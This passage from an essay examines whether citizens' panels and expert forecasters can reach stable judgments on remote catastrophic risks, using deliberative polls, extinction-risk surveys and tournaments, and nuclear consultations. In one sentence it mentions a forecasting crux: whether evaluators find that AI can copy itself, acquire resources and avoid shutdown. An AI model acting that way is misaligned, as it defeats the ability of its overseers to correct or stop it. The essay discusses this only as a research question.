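| Europolis | 3 days | 348 | 2–3 months | 729, before and after | Mostly held |
| Danish euro poll | Weekend | 364 | 3 months | Yes | Partly reverted |
| Edmonton | 42 hours over six Saturdays | 55 on the last day | 6 months | Separate poll, at the end only | Both changes held |
| Idaho | 1 day | 61 | 8–10 months | None in the analysis | Lower nuclear support held |
| America in One Room | Long weekend | 523 | 10 months | 844, before and after | Mostly reverted |
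| Kaposvár | Weekend | 108 | 14 months | 96, before and after | 2 lasting effects on 20 questions |

The two follow-ups that waited longest and had controls from the start, "America in One Room" and Kaposvár, found the least persistence. Idaho and Edmonton found more, but neither can separate the effect of deliberation from a general change in opinion. Because there are only six events, and they differ in country, subject and method, any apparent tendency for opinions to decay with time, or for longer deliberation to slow the decay, could be a coincidence.

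Dropouts also make the follow-up results less certain. Idaho lost 28% of its participants before the follow-up and Kaposvár 17%, while Europolis lost 44% of its control group. In Idaho, interviewers reached 13 of the 17 people who took part in every stage of the event but only 8 of the 15 who only heard the experts. If the people most impressed by an event are the most likely to stay in touch, follow-ups will overstate how long its effects last.

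### Why opinions go back or stay

The usual explanation for reversion is that people forget what persuaded them. NPR's *Factual climate change reporting can influence Americans positively, but not for long* (2022) describes a similar pattern among news readers, in an experiment where accurate articles improved people's beliefs about climate change only briefly. But forgetting facts can't fully explain reversion. A year after the event in Kaposvár, participants still knew more about matters such as welfare rules than they had before it, although most of their opinions had reverted. The Danish participants also kept much of what they had learned. Perhaps people remember the facts but lose track of how they bear on the decision.

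Social surroundings probably matter as much. Participants go home to friends, family and news sources that may present only one side. Those in "America in One Room" returned to a bitter election campaign after a weekend that had brought supporters of the two parties closer together. The Danish researchers suggested there may also be a bandwagon effect, in which people adopt opinions that fit the mood of the event and drop them once they leave.

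Boulianne and colleagues also use social surroundings to explain why opinions in Edmonton lasted. The panel started out more supportive of climate policy than the rest of the city, and deliberation brought its members closer to their neighbours. In the poll, residents averaged 3.26 on renewable energy, near the panel's final 3.37. On this account, going home reinforced the members' new opinions. If that is right, opinions last when they move towards the views of the people around the participant and fade when they move away. Panel members who came to accept a reactor their neighbours feared, or to fear an AI system their neighbours ignored, would then be unlikely to keep those opinions. The explanation fits the results from Edmonton and "America in One Room", but neither study was designed to test it.

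Researchers could more easily predict which opinions last if they knew why deliberation changes them. Sanders tested five explanations for the Europolis results: an unrepresentative sample, greater knowledge, better discussion, pressure to conform within small groups, and the influence of experts, politicians and other participants. None satisfactorily explained the changes.

### The defence of the fresh judgment

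Fishkin and colleagues argue that the purpose of a consultation is to find out what a cross-section of the public thinks while the issues are fresh and people have engaged with the competing arguments. In their view, that judgment can serve as a recommendation even if participants later revert to their earlier opinions. They expect memories to fade and one-sided news to regain its influence, and they see reversion as a problem only for the more ambitious hope of making society as a whole more deliberative.

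There are good reasons to prefer the judgment people reach just after deliberating. Courts don't ask jurors a year after a trial whether they would still convict, because by then the jurors have forgotten much of the testimony. A government has similar reasons to use the early judgment when it will act within weeks and can later reverse its decision. The Danish poll on the euro was followed by a vote within weeks, although almost none of the millions who voted had taken part in the deliberation.

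But the defence assumes that people's opinions right after deliberating were better than the ones they later went back to, and that depends on why they went back. If they forgot the evidence, the earlier opinion deserves more weight. If they had been swept up in the mood of the weekend, the later opinion is closer to what they really think. If they have since met a strong new argument, the later opinion is better informed. The average opinion in a follow-up survey doesn't show which of these happened.

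Some months after the deliberation, organisers could send half of the panel the original briefing to reread at home, then question everyone again. If opinions returned to their post-deliberation level only among those who reread it, forgetting would be the likely reason opinions had shifted. None of the teams described here tried this.

When a decision is irreversible, it matters a great deal why opinions revert after deliberation. Suppose a panel of 100 considers releasing an organism that nobody could recall. Before deliberating, 45 members are in favour. At the end 60 are, and a year later 47. A government that acts on the 60 has majority support at the time, but within a year most of the panel opposes something that can't be undone. The 60 may still have been right, but before the release the government would need some evidence that the later net loss of 13 supporters would come from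 forgetting rather than second thoughts.

Repeating the questionnaire without preparation would mostly measure how much of the first deliberation's effect had faded. The second round should be a proper deliberation, with critics who have had several months to look for flaws in the case that prevailed in the first round. Where delay does little harm, the burden of a second round is small compared with the harm of a permanent mistake.

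Decisions that come up for renewal raise a different difficulty, as when a reactor needs a new licence every ten years or an AI developer must seek permission for each more capable system. On Fishkin and colleagues' account, the first panel's recommendation reflects a judgment formed under conditions that have since ended. The panel's members may now hold the same opinions as anyone else, so the authority would have to convene an informed panel for every renewal. Treating the first recommendation as standing consent would require the panel's opinions to last, which, according to the defence, a consultation does not need.

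## Whether the answer depends on how a small probability is put

A second round of deliberation can't reveal a fault in the question if organisers word it the same way both times, as they normally do. A panel could give the same answer for years even though an equivalent wording would have produced a different one. In one survey about human extinction, changing the form of the question changed the typical answer by a factor of several hundred thousand.

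### Five per cent, or one in 15 million

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. They answered in percentages, and the median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said both figures fell between the estimates of experts and those of "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

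The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again using a different form. It showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The table also gives the expected deaths each median implies for a population of eight billion.

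| | Asked for a percentage | Shown examples and asked for "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Expected deaths | 400 million | about 530 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| Expected deaths | 160 million | about 270 |

The answers differ by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for AI. If a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as a technology is good, the rule in the first section gives a highest acceptable probability of about 0.1%. The 2% answer is 20 times that limit, and the answer of 1 in 30 million is about 1/30,000 of it. A government relying on such a survey could ban or permit the same technology depending on which form its pollster chose.

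One reply is that the examples acted as anchors, numbers that pull later estimates towards them. When the institute removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest one left. Karger suggests that they may have had a poor sense of small probabilities, or may just have meant that the risk was very low.

But asking for a percentage can also anchor answers. It encourages people to choose whole numbers between 1 and 99, so someone may write "2%" to mean "hardly any chance". Karger's example is Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. She told a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%.

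The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to four groups, with and without examples in each format. Some evidence suggests that format alone matters. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone who wants to express a faint worry may therefore need to give a lower probability in the "1 in X" form. That effect seems too small to explain a 750,000-fold difference, so the examples probably account for most of it.

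Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the second form on experts. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected a smaller effect among experts because most already had considered views.

The very low answers are hard to defend as literal estimates, and few respondents can have meant them that way. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put the annual risk of dying in an earthquake in the United States at 1 in 9 million. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 in 15 million is therefore saying that everyone is less likely to die over more than 70 years than a particular American is to die in an earthquake this year.

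A tiny probability also requires great confidence in the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the chance of a disaster only if the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose someone argues that the risk from AI is 1 in 30 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The possibility of a flaw alone then contributes a risk of 1 in a million, which makes the total about 31 times the original estimate. This is a reason to distrust the 1 in 30 million figure, but it doesn't show that 2% is right. The same reasoning applies to the experts' figures in a panel's briefing.

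### When the size of the risk hardly matters

The problem remains when people are told the probability instead of being asked for it, because they may pay little attention to it. The legal scholar Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when a bad outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on the outcome and largely ignore its likelihood.

His clearest evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, in which Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid an imaginary experiment. When the experiment carried a 1% chance of a $20 penalty, the median offer was $1, and when the chance was 99%, it was $18. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the median offers were $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. Making the chance 99 times as large raised the median offer 18-fold for the penalty but by less than half for the shock.

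Sunstein's own experiment gave weaker results. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk of either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000 from arsenic in drinking water. The tenfold larger risk raised the average offer by 173% when he described the cancer plainly and by 81% when he described it in gruesome terms, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. However, Sunstein and Zeckhauser later found in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011) that offers did not vary with a tenfold change in the arsenic risk when the description was vivid.

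Fear of a particular technology can outweigh very large differences in risk. Sunstein describes experiments by Peter Sandman and others that compared nuclear waste with radon, a radioactive gas that causes less outrage. Outrage affected how threatened people felt almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did. After the researchers compared the risks with normal levels, outrage still had nearly as much effect as a 2,000-fold difference.

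People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a small risk as zero. In one study Sunstein cites, 90% of people who heard that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million, said they would not wear a seatbelt. *High Stakes Decision Making* reports that many residents of places that might host nuclear waste dismiss the danger as negligible. One panel member could therefore ignore a risk that another fixates on, even if both read the same figure.

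People also prefer cutting a risk from 1% to zero over cutting it from 4% to 3%, although both save the same number of lives on average. This preference for eliminating a risk may make a ban more attractive than safeguards, which rarely reduce a risk to zero.

Some researchers think this literature underrates the public. They argue that people fear nuclear waste more than radon partly because others impose the risk on them or because its burden falls unfairly, and that they may be weighing those things sensibly. Sunstein accepts some of this, but thinks neglect of probability explains much of the gap between lay people and experts. He also allows that focusing on the worst case can be reasonable when nobody can assign a probability. This matters for AI because a catastrophic loss of control has no track record, and people can fairly be accused of neglecting a probability only where someone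 has a well-founded estimate of it.

### Comparisons that help

Even without strong emotion, people find a small probability hard to judge on its own. In experiments that Sunstein describes, Howard Kunreuther and his co-authors found that people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million when each person saw only one of the figures. Most would know that the first risk is the largest if they saw all three, but someone who sees only "1 in a million" has nothing to compare it with.

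Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told people how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant, and tested whether comparisons with other dangers, such as fatal car accidents, helped them judge how safe different plants were. People needed fairly rich context, not just a bare comparison, to tell the plants apart. In particular, they needed scenarios placed at different points on the probability scale, which let them draw on their own feelings about risk.

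Kunreuther and colleagues gave people a probability and used comparisons with familiar dangers to help them understand it. The extinction survey also used comparisons, but respondents were given no probability, and the examples apparently suggested one to them. A panel's organisers can therefore use comparisons to explain an expert's estimate, but should be wary of using them when asking members for their own estimates.

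Seeing several risks side by side helps less than one might expect. In one study that Sunstein cites, people were willing to pay more to remove 12 chances in 100,000 of a serious injury than to remove 4 in 100,000, but only 20% more, although the first reduction is three times as large.

### How bad would extinction be?

Judgments about the size of the loss, the other half of the calculation, also depend on what people have in mind when they answer. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the gap was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Anyone who chooses the second gap treats extinction as more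 than twice as bad as the death of 80%.

Only 23% of the British respondents did so without a prompt. Other random groups answered altered versions of the question:

| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
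| Survivors' descendants will have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly of the immediate deaths and overlook the loss of everything that might have come later. Results from the sterility version support this in Britain, but the increase in the American sample was not quite significant.

Only some of these versions test whether wording alone changes the answer. Telling people that the future would be wonderful gives them new information, and it is sensible for them to respond to it. The reminder comes closer to a pure change of wording, since it mostly spells out what extinction means, and it roughly doubled the share in both countries. Organisers can't avoid the choice by leaving the reminder out, because not mentioning future generations also affects the answer. They can at least invite witnesses who disagree about how much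 future generations matter, and ask members for their reasons.

### A dispute among experts

Specialists can also misread a question about probability. One survey of a standing panel of AI experts described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched reality. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* instead reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030.

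Forecasting what share of a panel will choose a scenario is different from estimating the scenario's probability. An expert would answer "30%" whether barely confident or nearly certain that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario. The pseudonymous writer titotal explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute reworded its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

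Critics also objected that the survey offered nothing slower than the "slow" scenario. One of the report's authors, who was not speaking officially for the institute, replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, so the slow scenario covered anything slower. One critic thought even the slow scenario was extremely ambitious, while some of the institute's respondents believed it had already come true. If two such people gave the same percentage, they would be making different forecasts.

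None of this involved a tiny probability or a lay panel. But if AI experts and professional forecasters can disagree about what an answer means, members of a citizens' assembly need a chance to explain their answers.

### What deliberation might repair

Deliberation could remedy several of these faults. Panel members have time to see a risk in several formats, as *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends, and to compare it with dangers they know. Someone who writes "2%" can hear that this means one chance in 50 and decide whether they meant that. Members can also consider different levels of risk together instead of judging one figure alone.

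Discussing a danger may also make people worry about it more. Sunstein cites studies in which discussion of an unlikely risk increased people's concern even when it consisted mostly of credible reassurance, perhaps because it made the disaster easier to picture. In another experiment he describes, people received conflicting accounts of a danger from industry and government, and gave more weight to the more alarming account, whichever source it came from. If panels react in the same way, even a carefully balanced briefing could make them more worried. This could explain the fall in support for nuclear power at the Idaho event, but participants may instead have heard good arguments against it.

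None of the deliberative polls and panels described so far tested whether deliberation makes judgments less sensitive to wording. Organisers could test this fairly simply by describing the same risk as a percentage to half of the small groups and as "1 in X" to the other half, then checking whether the gap between their verdicts narrows by the end. The event would need to be large. Even with 200 people in each half, groups of ten and the clustering assumed earlier, chance alone could produce a gap of about 14 points, so smaller effects would be hard to detect.

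Karger described a related experiment that asks people about rare events of known frequency, such as deaths from lightning, so researchers can tell which form of question produces the most accurate answers. Early results, from a few hundred people, suggested that some forms work better than others. The experiment can't show whether the best form for lightning is also the best for AI, because nobody can check the answers about AI.

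### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Much depends on what organisers ask a panel to decide. About the reactor from the earlier example, they could ask any of these:

- What is the chance of a severe accident over the reactor's life?
- What chance of a severe accident would be acceptable in return for the electricity?
- Which safeguards should the operator provide if the chance is 1 in 30, and which if it is 1 in 300 or 1 in 3,000?

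The first is a question of fact, and panel members have no special insight into it just because they are typical of the population. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk* compared forecasts on 38 short-term questions and found that experts and superforecasters both did substantially better than educated members of the public. Those questions had answers by 2025, so the result doesn't show that experts are good at estimating the chance of extinction, but it gives no reason to prefer a lay panel's estimate.

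How much risk to accept is a question of values, and the public has a much stronger claim to be heard on it. But a panel asked for a figure for acceptable risk could have the same problem with formats. Someone who would write "1%" on one form might write "1 in a million" on another. Telling members the risk and asking whether they accept it avoids this problem, but the experiments on probability neglect suggest that many would give the same answer if the risk were ten times as large.

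Asking members which safeguards they want at each of several stated probabilities is more promising, because they see the probabilities together and have to say what difference the changes make. If a panel wants the same safeguards at 1 in 30 and at 1 in 3,000, the organisers can ask why. Some members may reject any such gamble on principle, while others may not have taken in the numbers. Karger raises the possibility that people who disagree greatly about the size of a risk would still agree on sensible measures, such as liability rules for AI. If so, a panel could reach a stable decision about safeguards without a stable estimate of the danger.

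If a panel gives a conditional answer, someone else still has to supply the probability. Suppose a panel would permit an AI system with ordinary safeguards if the chance of catastrophe by 2030 were below 0.1%, and would forbid it otherwise. The AI experts' median estimates for slow and rapid progress fall on opposite sides of 0.1%, so the panel would also have to decide how the government should act when estimates conflict. For example, the government could use the middle estimate or the highest one that a competent expert defends. That choice is about how much caution the public wants, so a panel is well placed to make it.

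## Whether argument brings informed people to agree on a remote risk

A panel would need no rule for conflicting estimates if the experts could reach agreement through argument. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave 169 people a good opportunity to do so. It brought them together online for four months and offered cash for persuasive arguments about the chance of human extinction.

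### Four months of paid argument

Some participants were specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens, and the rest were superforecasters. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters. The organisers then merged specialist teams with superforecaster teams, which discussed and revised the forecasts again. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and reasoning and could revise once more. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and the winners received prizes. The participants wrote about five million words.

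Their median estimates for the period to 2100 were:

| Event | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Asteroids or other natural causes bring extinction | 0.004% | almost the same |

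The two groups agreed on the risk in the last row, for which millions of years of evidence provide a base rate, so the specialists were not more pessimistic about everything.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially influenced the other group's forecasts. The estimated probability of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3% among AI specialists and from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the specialists' final estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', so multiplying each by the size of the loss would give expected losses that far apart. Karger puts little weight on the narrowing, partly because news of growing attention to AI safety may have reassured the specialists during those months.

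Both judgments therefore passed a severe test, since each survived months of objections from well-informed opponents. Yet 3% and 0.38% can't both be good estimates of the same risk. Holding up against every critic is some evidence for a panel's verdict, but it may only mean that people rarely change their minds about such risks.

### Why neither side moved

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann that narrows down the possible reasons for lasting disagreement. Suppose perfectly rational people share the same prior, which is the probability they would assign before seeing any evidence. If they all know one another's current estimates and know that everyone is rational, those estimates must be identical. People who still disagree must therefore be less than perfectly rational, have different priors, or not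 really know what the others believe.

Karger and colleagues favour the first explanation, suggesting that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when nobody is likely to prove them wrong. A bad forecast for 2100, unlike one for 2024, can't embarrass its author within two years. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

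The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive late would show the same pattern. The second is harder to explain without bias, but it is evidence against only one side and doesn't explain why the superforecasters also kept to their views.

The other possibility is that the groups started from different but reasonable assumptions. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how far apart this can leave people who reason perfectly well:

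odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1%, a worried expert puts it at 25%, and both agree that a piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. The sceptic's estimate rises to 0.3% and the expert's to 50%. Their odds still differ by a factor of 333, and the gap in percentage points has doubled. The sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333 to reach the expert's original estimate.

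*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up for which the institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI in April and May 2023. It chose them because they disagreed, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how much experts in general disagree. Over eight weeks they read, exchanged arguments online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to policymakers and the public beginning to take notice of AI risk.

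Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle. The groups also differed little about the near future. The researchers asked them to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The sceptics thought such a finding had about a 1% chance of occurring, though Karger said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold.

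The disagreement looked different over longer periods. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant kinds of mental work. The sceptics put the chance of a set of bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction and a collapse in population or well-being, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

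Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both observations have some basis in history, and it is unclear which is the better guide to AI. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. General outlook may also matter. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people in the 2022 tournament who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks.

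Different starting assumptions probably explain enough of the disagreement that bias is not its only cause. Both can contribute, because people can defend a reasonable assumption unreasonably.

Commenters on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the tournament's specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. The specialists' 3% is therefore a poor guide to what specialists in general believe. Some participants also blamed slow written exchanges for the lack of persuasion. The follow-up used video calls, which largely answers that complaint.

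### How the forecasts turned out

A lay panel that can't judge the experts' arguments might look at their forecasting records instead. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and three other tests of AI ability, the specialists had given what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

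The specialists were less wrong than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. The specialists did worse on green hydrogen, for example. They expected it to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

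The superforecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and their estimate of extinction risk should probably rise to the extent that it relied on that expectation. But the institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risk. The participants most and least worried about AI had made broadly similar short-run forecasts, so the results gave little reason to trust one group over the other. A panel that compared their records would therefore learn something about AI's abilities but very little about the chance of extinction.

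### An evening at Harvard

Most members of a lay panel know far less about AI risk than the people in the tournament and may respond to argument differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

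About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| How much people had heard before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
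|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing. Only people who called themselves experts are in the last row, and there were just ten of them, two of whom changed their views, so the fall there could easily be chance. The general pattern is clearer, and it fits the tournament, where people who already knew the arguments mostly did not change theirs. An argument should have the most effect on people hearing it for the first time.

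The newcomers' final estimates give some reason to doubt that they were simply catching up. Before the event, estimates did not depend on how much people had heard about the subject. Afterwards, people less familiar with it tended to give higher estimates than those more familiar. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, after only an hour on the subject.

Everyone in the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. They heard the case from a single advocate, Soares, who was also one of the study's two authors, and answered again straight afterwards. The study had no control group or later survey. To find out whether newcomers follow the argument or the speaker, organisers could randomly assign half of an audience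 to hear a competent sceptic first. If that half moved down by 12 points and stayed there after hearing Soares, a panel's estimate would depend on the order of its witnesses.

### Like-minded groups and mixed ones

The Harvard audience leaned towards concern from the start, and although most people's estimates stayed the same, the average moved further towards concern. Psychologists have long seen similar shifts and call them group polarisation. After a discussion, members of a group tend to hold a more extreme version of the view they already favoured. For example, Chicago Booth's *Polarization* reports that juries tend to award punitive damages far higher than the median juror preferred before deliberating.

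In *What Happened on Deliberation Day*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 citizens of Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, became more liberal on all three issues, while groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, became more conservative. Members of each group came to agree more with one another, and the difference between the two cities grew. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) add in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that even the opinions people gave anonymously became more extreme and more alike, so they were not just going along with the group in public.

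These groups were like-minded by design. Two panels that polarised in the same way could hear the same evidence about a reactor and reach opposite verdicts because one began slightly in favour and the other slightly against. Deliberative polls, however, assign people to groups at random, and Sunstein (2000) accepted that these groups do not systematically polarise. He attributed this to the setting, in which participants receive material on each issue.

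The 21 deliberative polls that Luskin and colleagues pooled provide a much larger test, with 372 small groups and 139 policy issues. With opinions scored from 0 to 1, the researchers measured three possible distortions in each of the 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue:

- homogenisation: how much the spread of opinion within the group (its standard deviation) shrank
- polarisation: how far the group's average moved towards the nearer end of the scale
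- domination: how far the average moved towards the initial views of the group's men, or of its better-educated or richer members

All three should be common and large if people were mainly seeking approval or deferring to confident people, but each should occur in about half the pairings and average close to zero if they were weighing the merits.

| | Share of pairings where it occurred | Average size |
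|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

The negative figure for polarisation means that groups moved slightly towards the middle on average. For comparison, if 5 members of a group of 20 each lower their score by a tenth of the scale, the group's average moves by 0.025. Opinions within groups grew a little more alike, but the results did not resemble those from Colorado.

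This is a good answer to the claim that deliberation inevitably drives people to extremes. It is a weaker defence of citizens' assemblies, because Luskin and colleagues attribute the result partly to features that assemblies lack. Participants in deliberative polls don't have to reach a joint decision, and they are firmly discouraged from holding votes or shows of hands along the way. Assembly members have to agree on a text and vote on it, which gives them a reason to side with an emerging majority. The polls also measured how much people favoured various policies, so they don't show whether groups exaggerate or play down an unlikely catastrophe.

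### Agreeing on precautions

People with weeks of preparation still gave probabilities more than a hundredfold apart, so a lay panel is unlikely to agree on one. If its members all arrived at 5%, the most likely reasons would be a shared briefing or one persuasive witness, since they would have no evidence that the experts lacked.

The panel may not need to agree on a probability. The rule in the first section sets a highest acceptable probability, which depends on how many times worse the catastrophe would be than the technology is good. Two experts with different estimates will still agree on what to do if both estimates fall on the same side of that limit:

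| Estimates of the risk from AI by 2100 | Both accept the gamble | They disagree | Both refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% and 3% (tournament) | Loss under 32 times the benefit | 32 to 262 times | Over 262 times |
| 0.12% and 20% (follow-up) | Loss under 4 times the benefit | 4 to 832 times | Over 832 times |

Someone who thinks extinction would be 1,000 times as bad as AI is good should refuse all four gambles, whichever expert is right. But people's judgments of how bad extinction would be also change with the wording.

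Some of the sceptics reasoned similarly. Many considered their own estimates worryingly high. One, quoted by the Forecasting Research Institute, wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%, because both are "too damn high". But these sceptics were willing to spend 80 hours on the subject. Karger recalled three superforecasters who declined to join the 2022 tournament because they didn't think the risks were serious. Those three might not support the same precautions.

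Agreement also gets harder as precautions become more expensive. Halving a 3% chance that eight billion people die would save 120 million lives on average, and halving a 0.38% chance would save about 15 million. Either figure could justify safety tests or the liability rules that Karger mentioned. But someone who believes the risk is 3% should be willing to pay about eight times as much to halve it as someone who believes it is 0.38%, so they could disagree about a long halt to development.

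A panel could also reason with a range of probabilities. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, which a single probability often represents poorly. If a die has a star on one side and may have stars on three others, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and a cautious person might plan for the higher figure. With AI, the ends of the range are also uncertain, since Karger warns that the truth may lie outside both groups' estimates.

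*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) shows where the groups stop agreeing on what to do. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to ask whether faster scientific progress is desirable if it also brings forward the ability to engineer deadly viruses. In his model, if the end of civilisation is left out, faster science is desirable unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15% of people each year. Both groups' forecasts are well below that, so both imply that faster science is desirable.

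Once he included extinction, the two groups' forecasts led to different conclusions. He calculated that the specialists' forecasts imply an annual risk 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, anyone who accepts the specialists' figure and values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want science to speed up. With the superforecasters' figure, only someone who values the future enormously more than that would object to faster science. A panel considering whether to speed up science could agree on how to prepare for ordinary pandemics, but it would have to decide which group's estimate of extinction risk to act on.

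## What deliberating panels decided about nuclear power

Governments have put nuclear questions to panels of citizens without first settling which experts were right about the danger. Japan did so in 2012, South Australia in 2016 and South Korea in 2017. Nuclear power is a good test of whether separate panels can reach the same answer about a tail risk, because these deliberations were large and two of them left detailed official records. Each panel answered a different question, so their conclusions do not necessarily conflict. Japanese participants moved towards abolishing nuclear power, South Koreans voted to finish two reactors, and South Australians refused to store other countries' waste.

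### Two part-built reactors in South Korea

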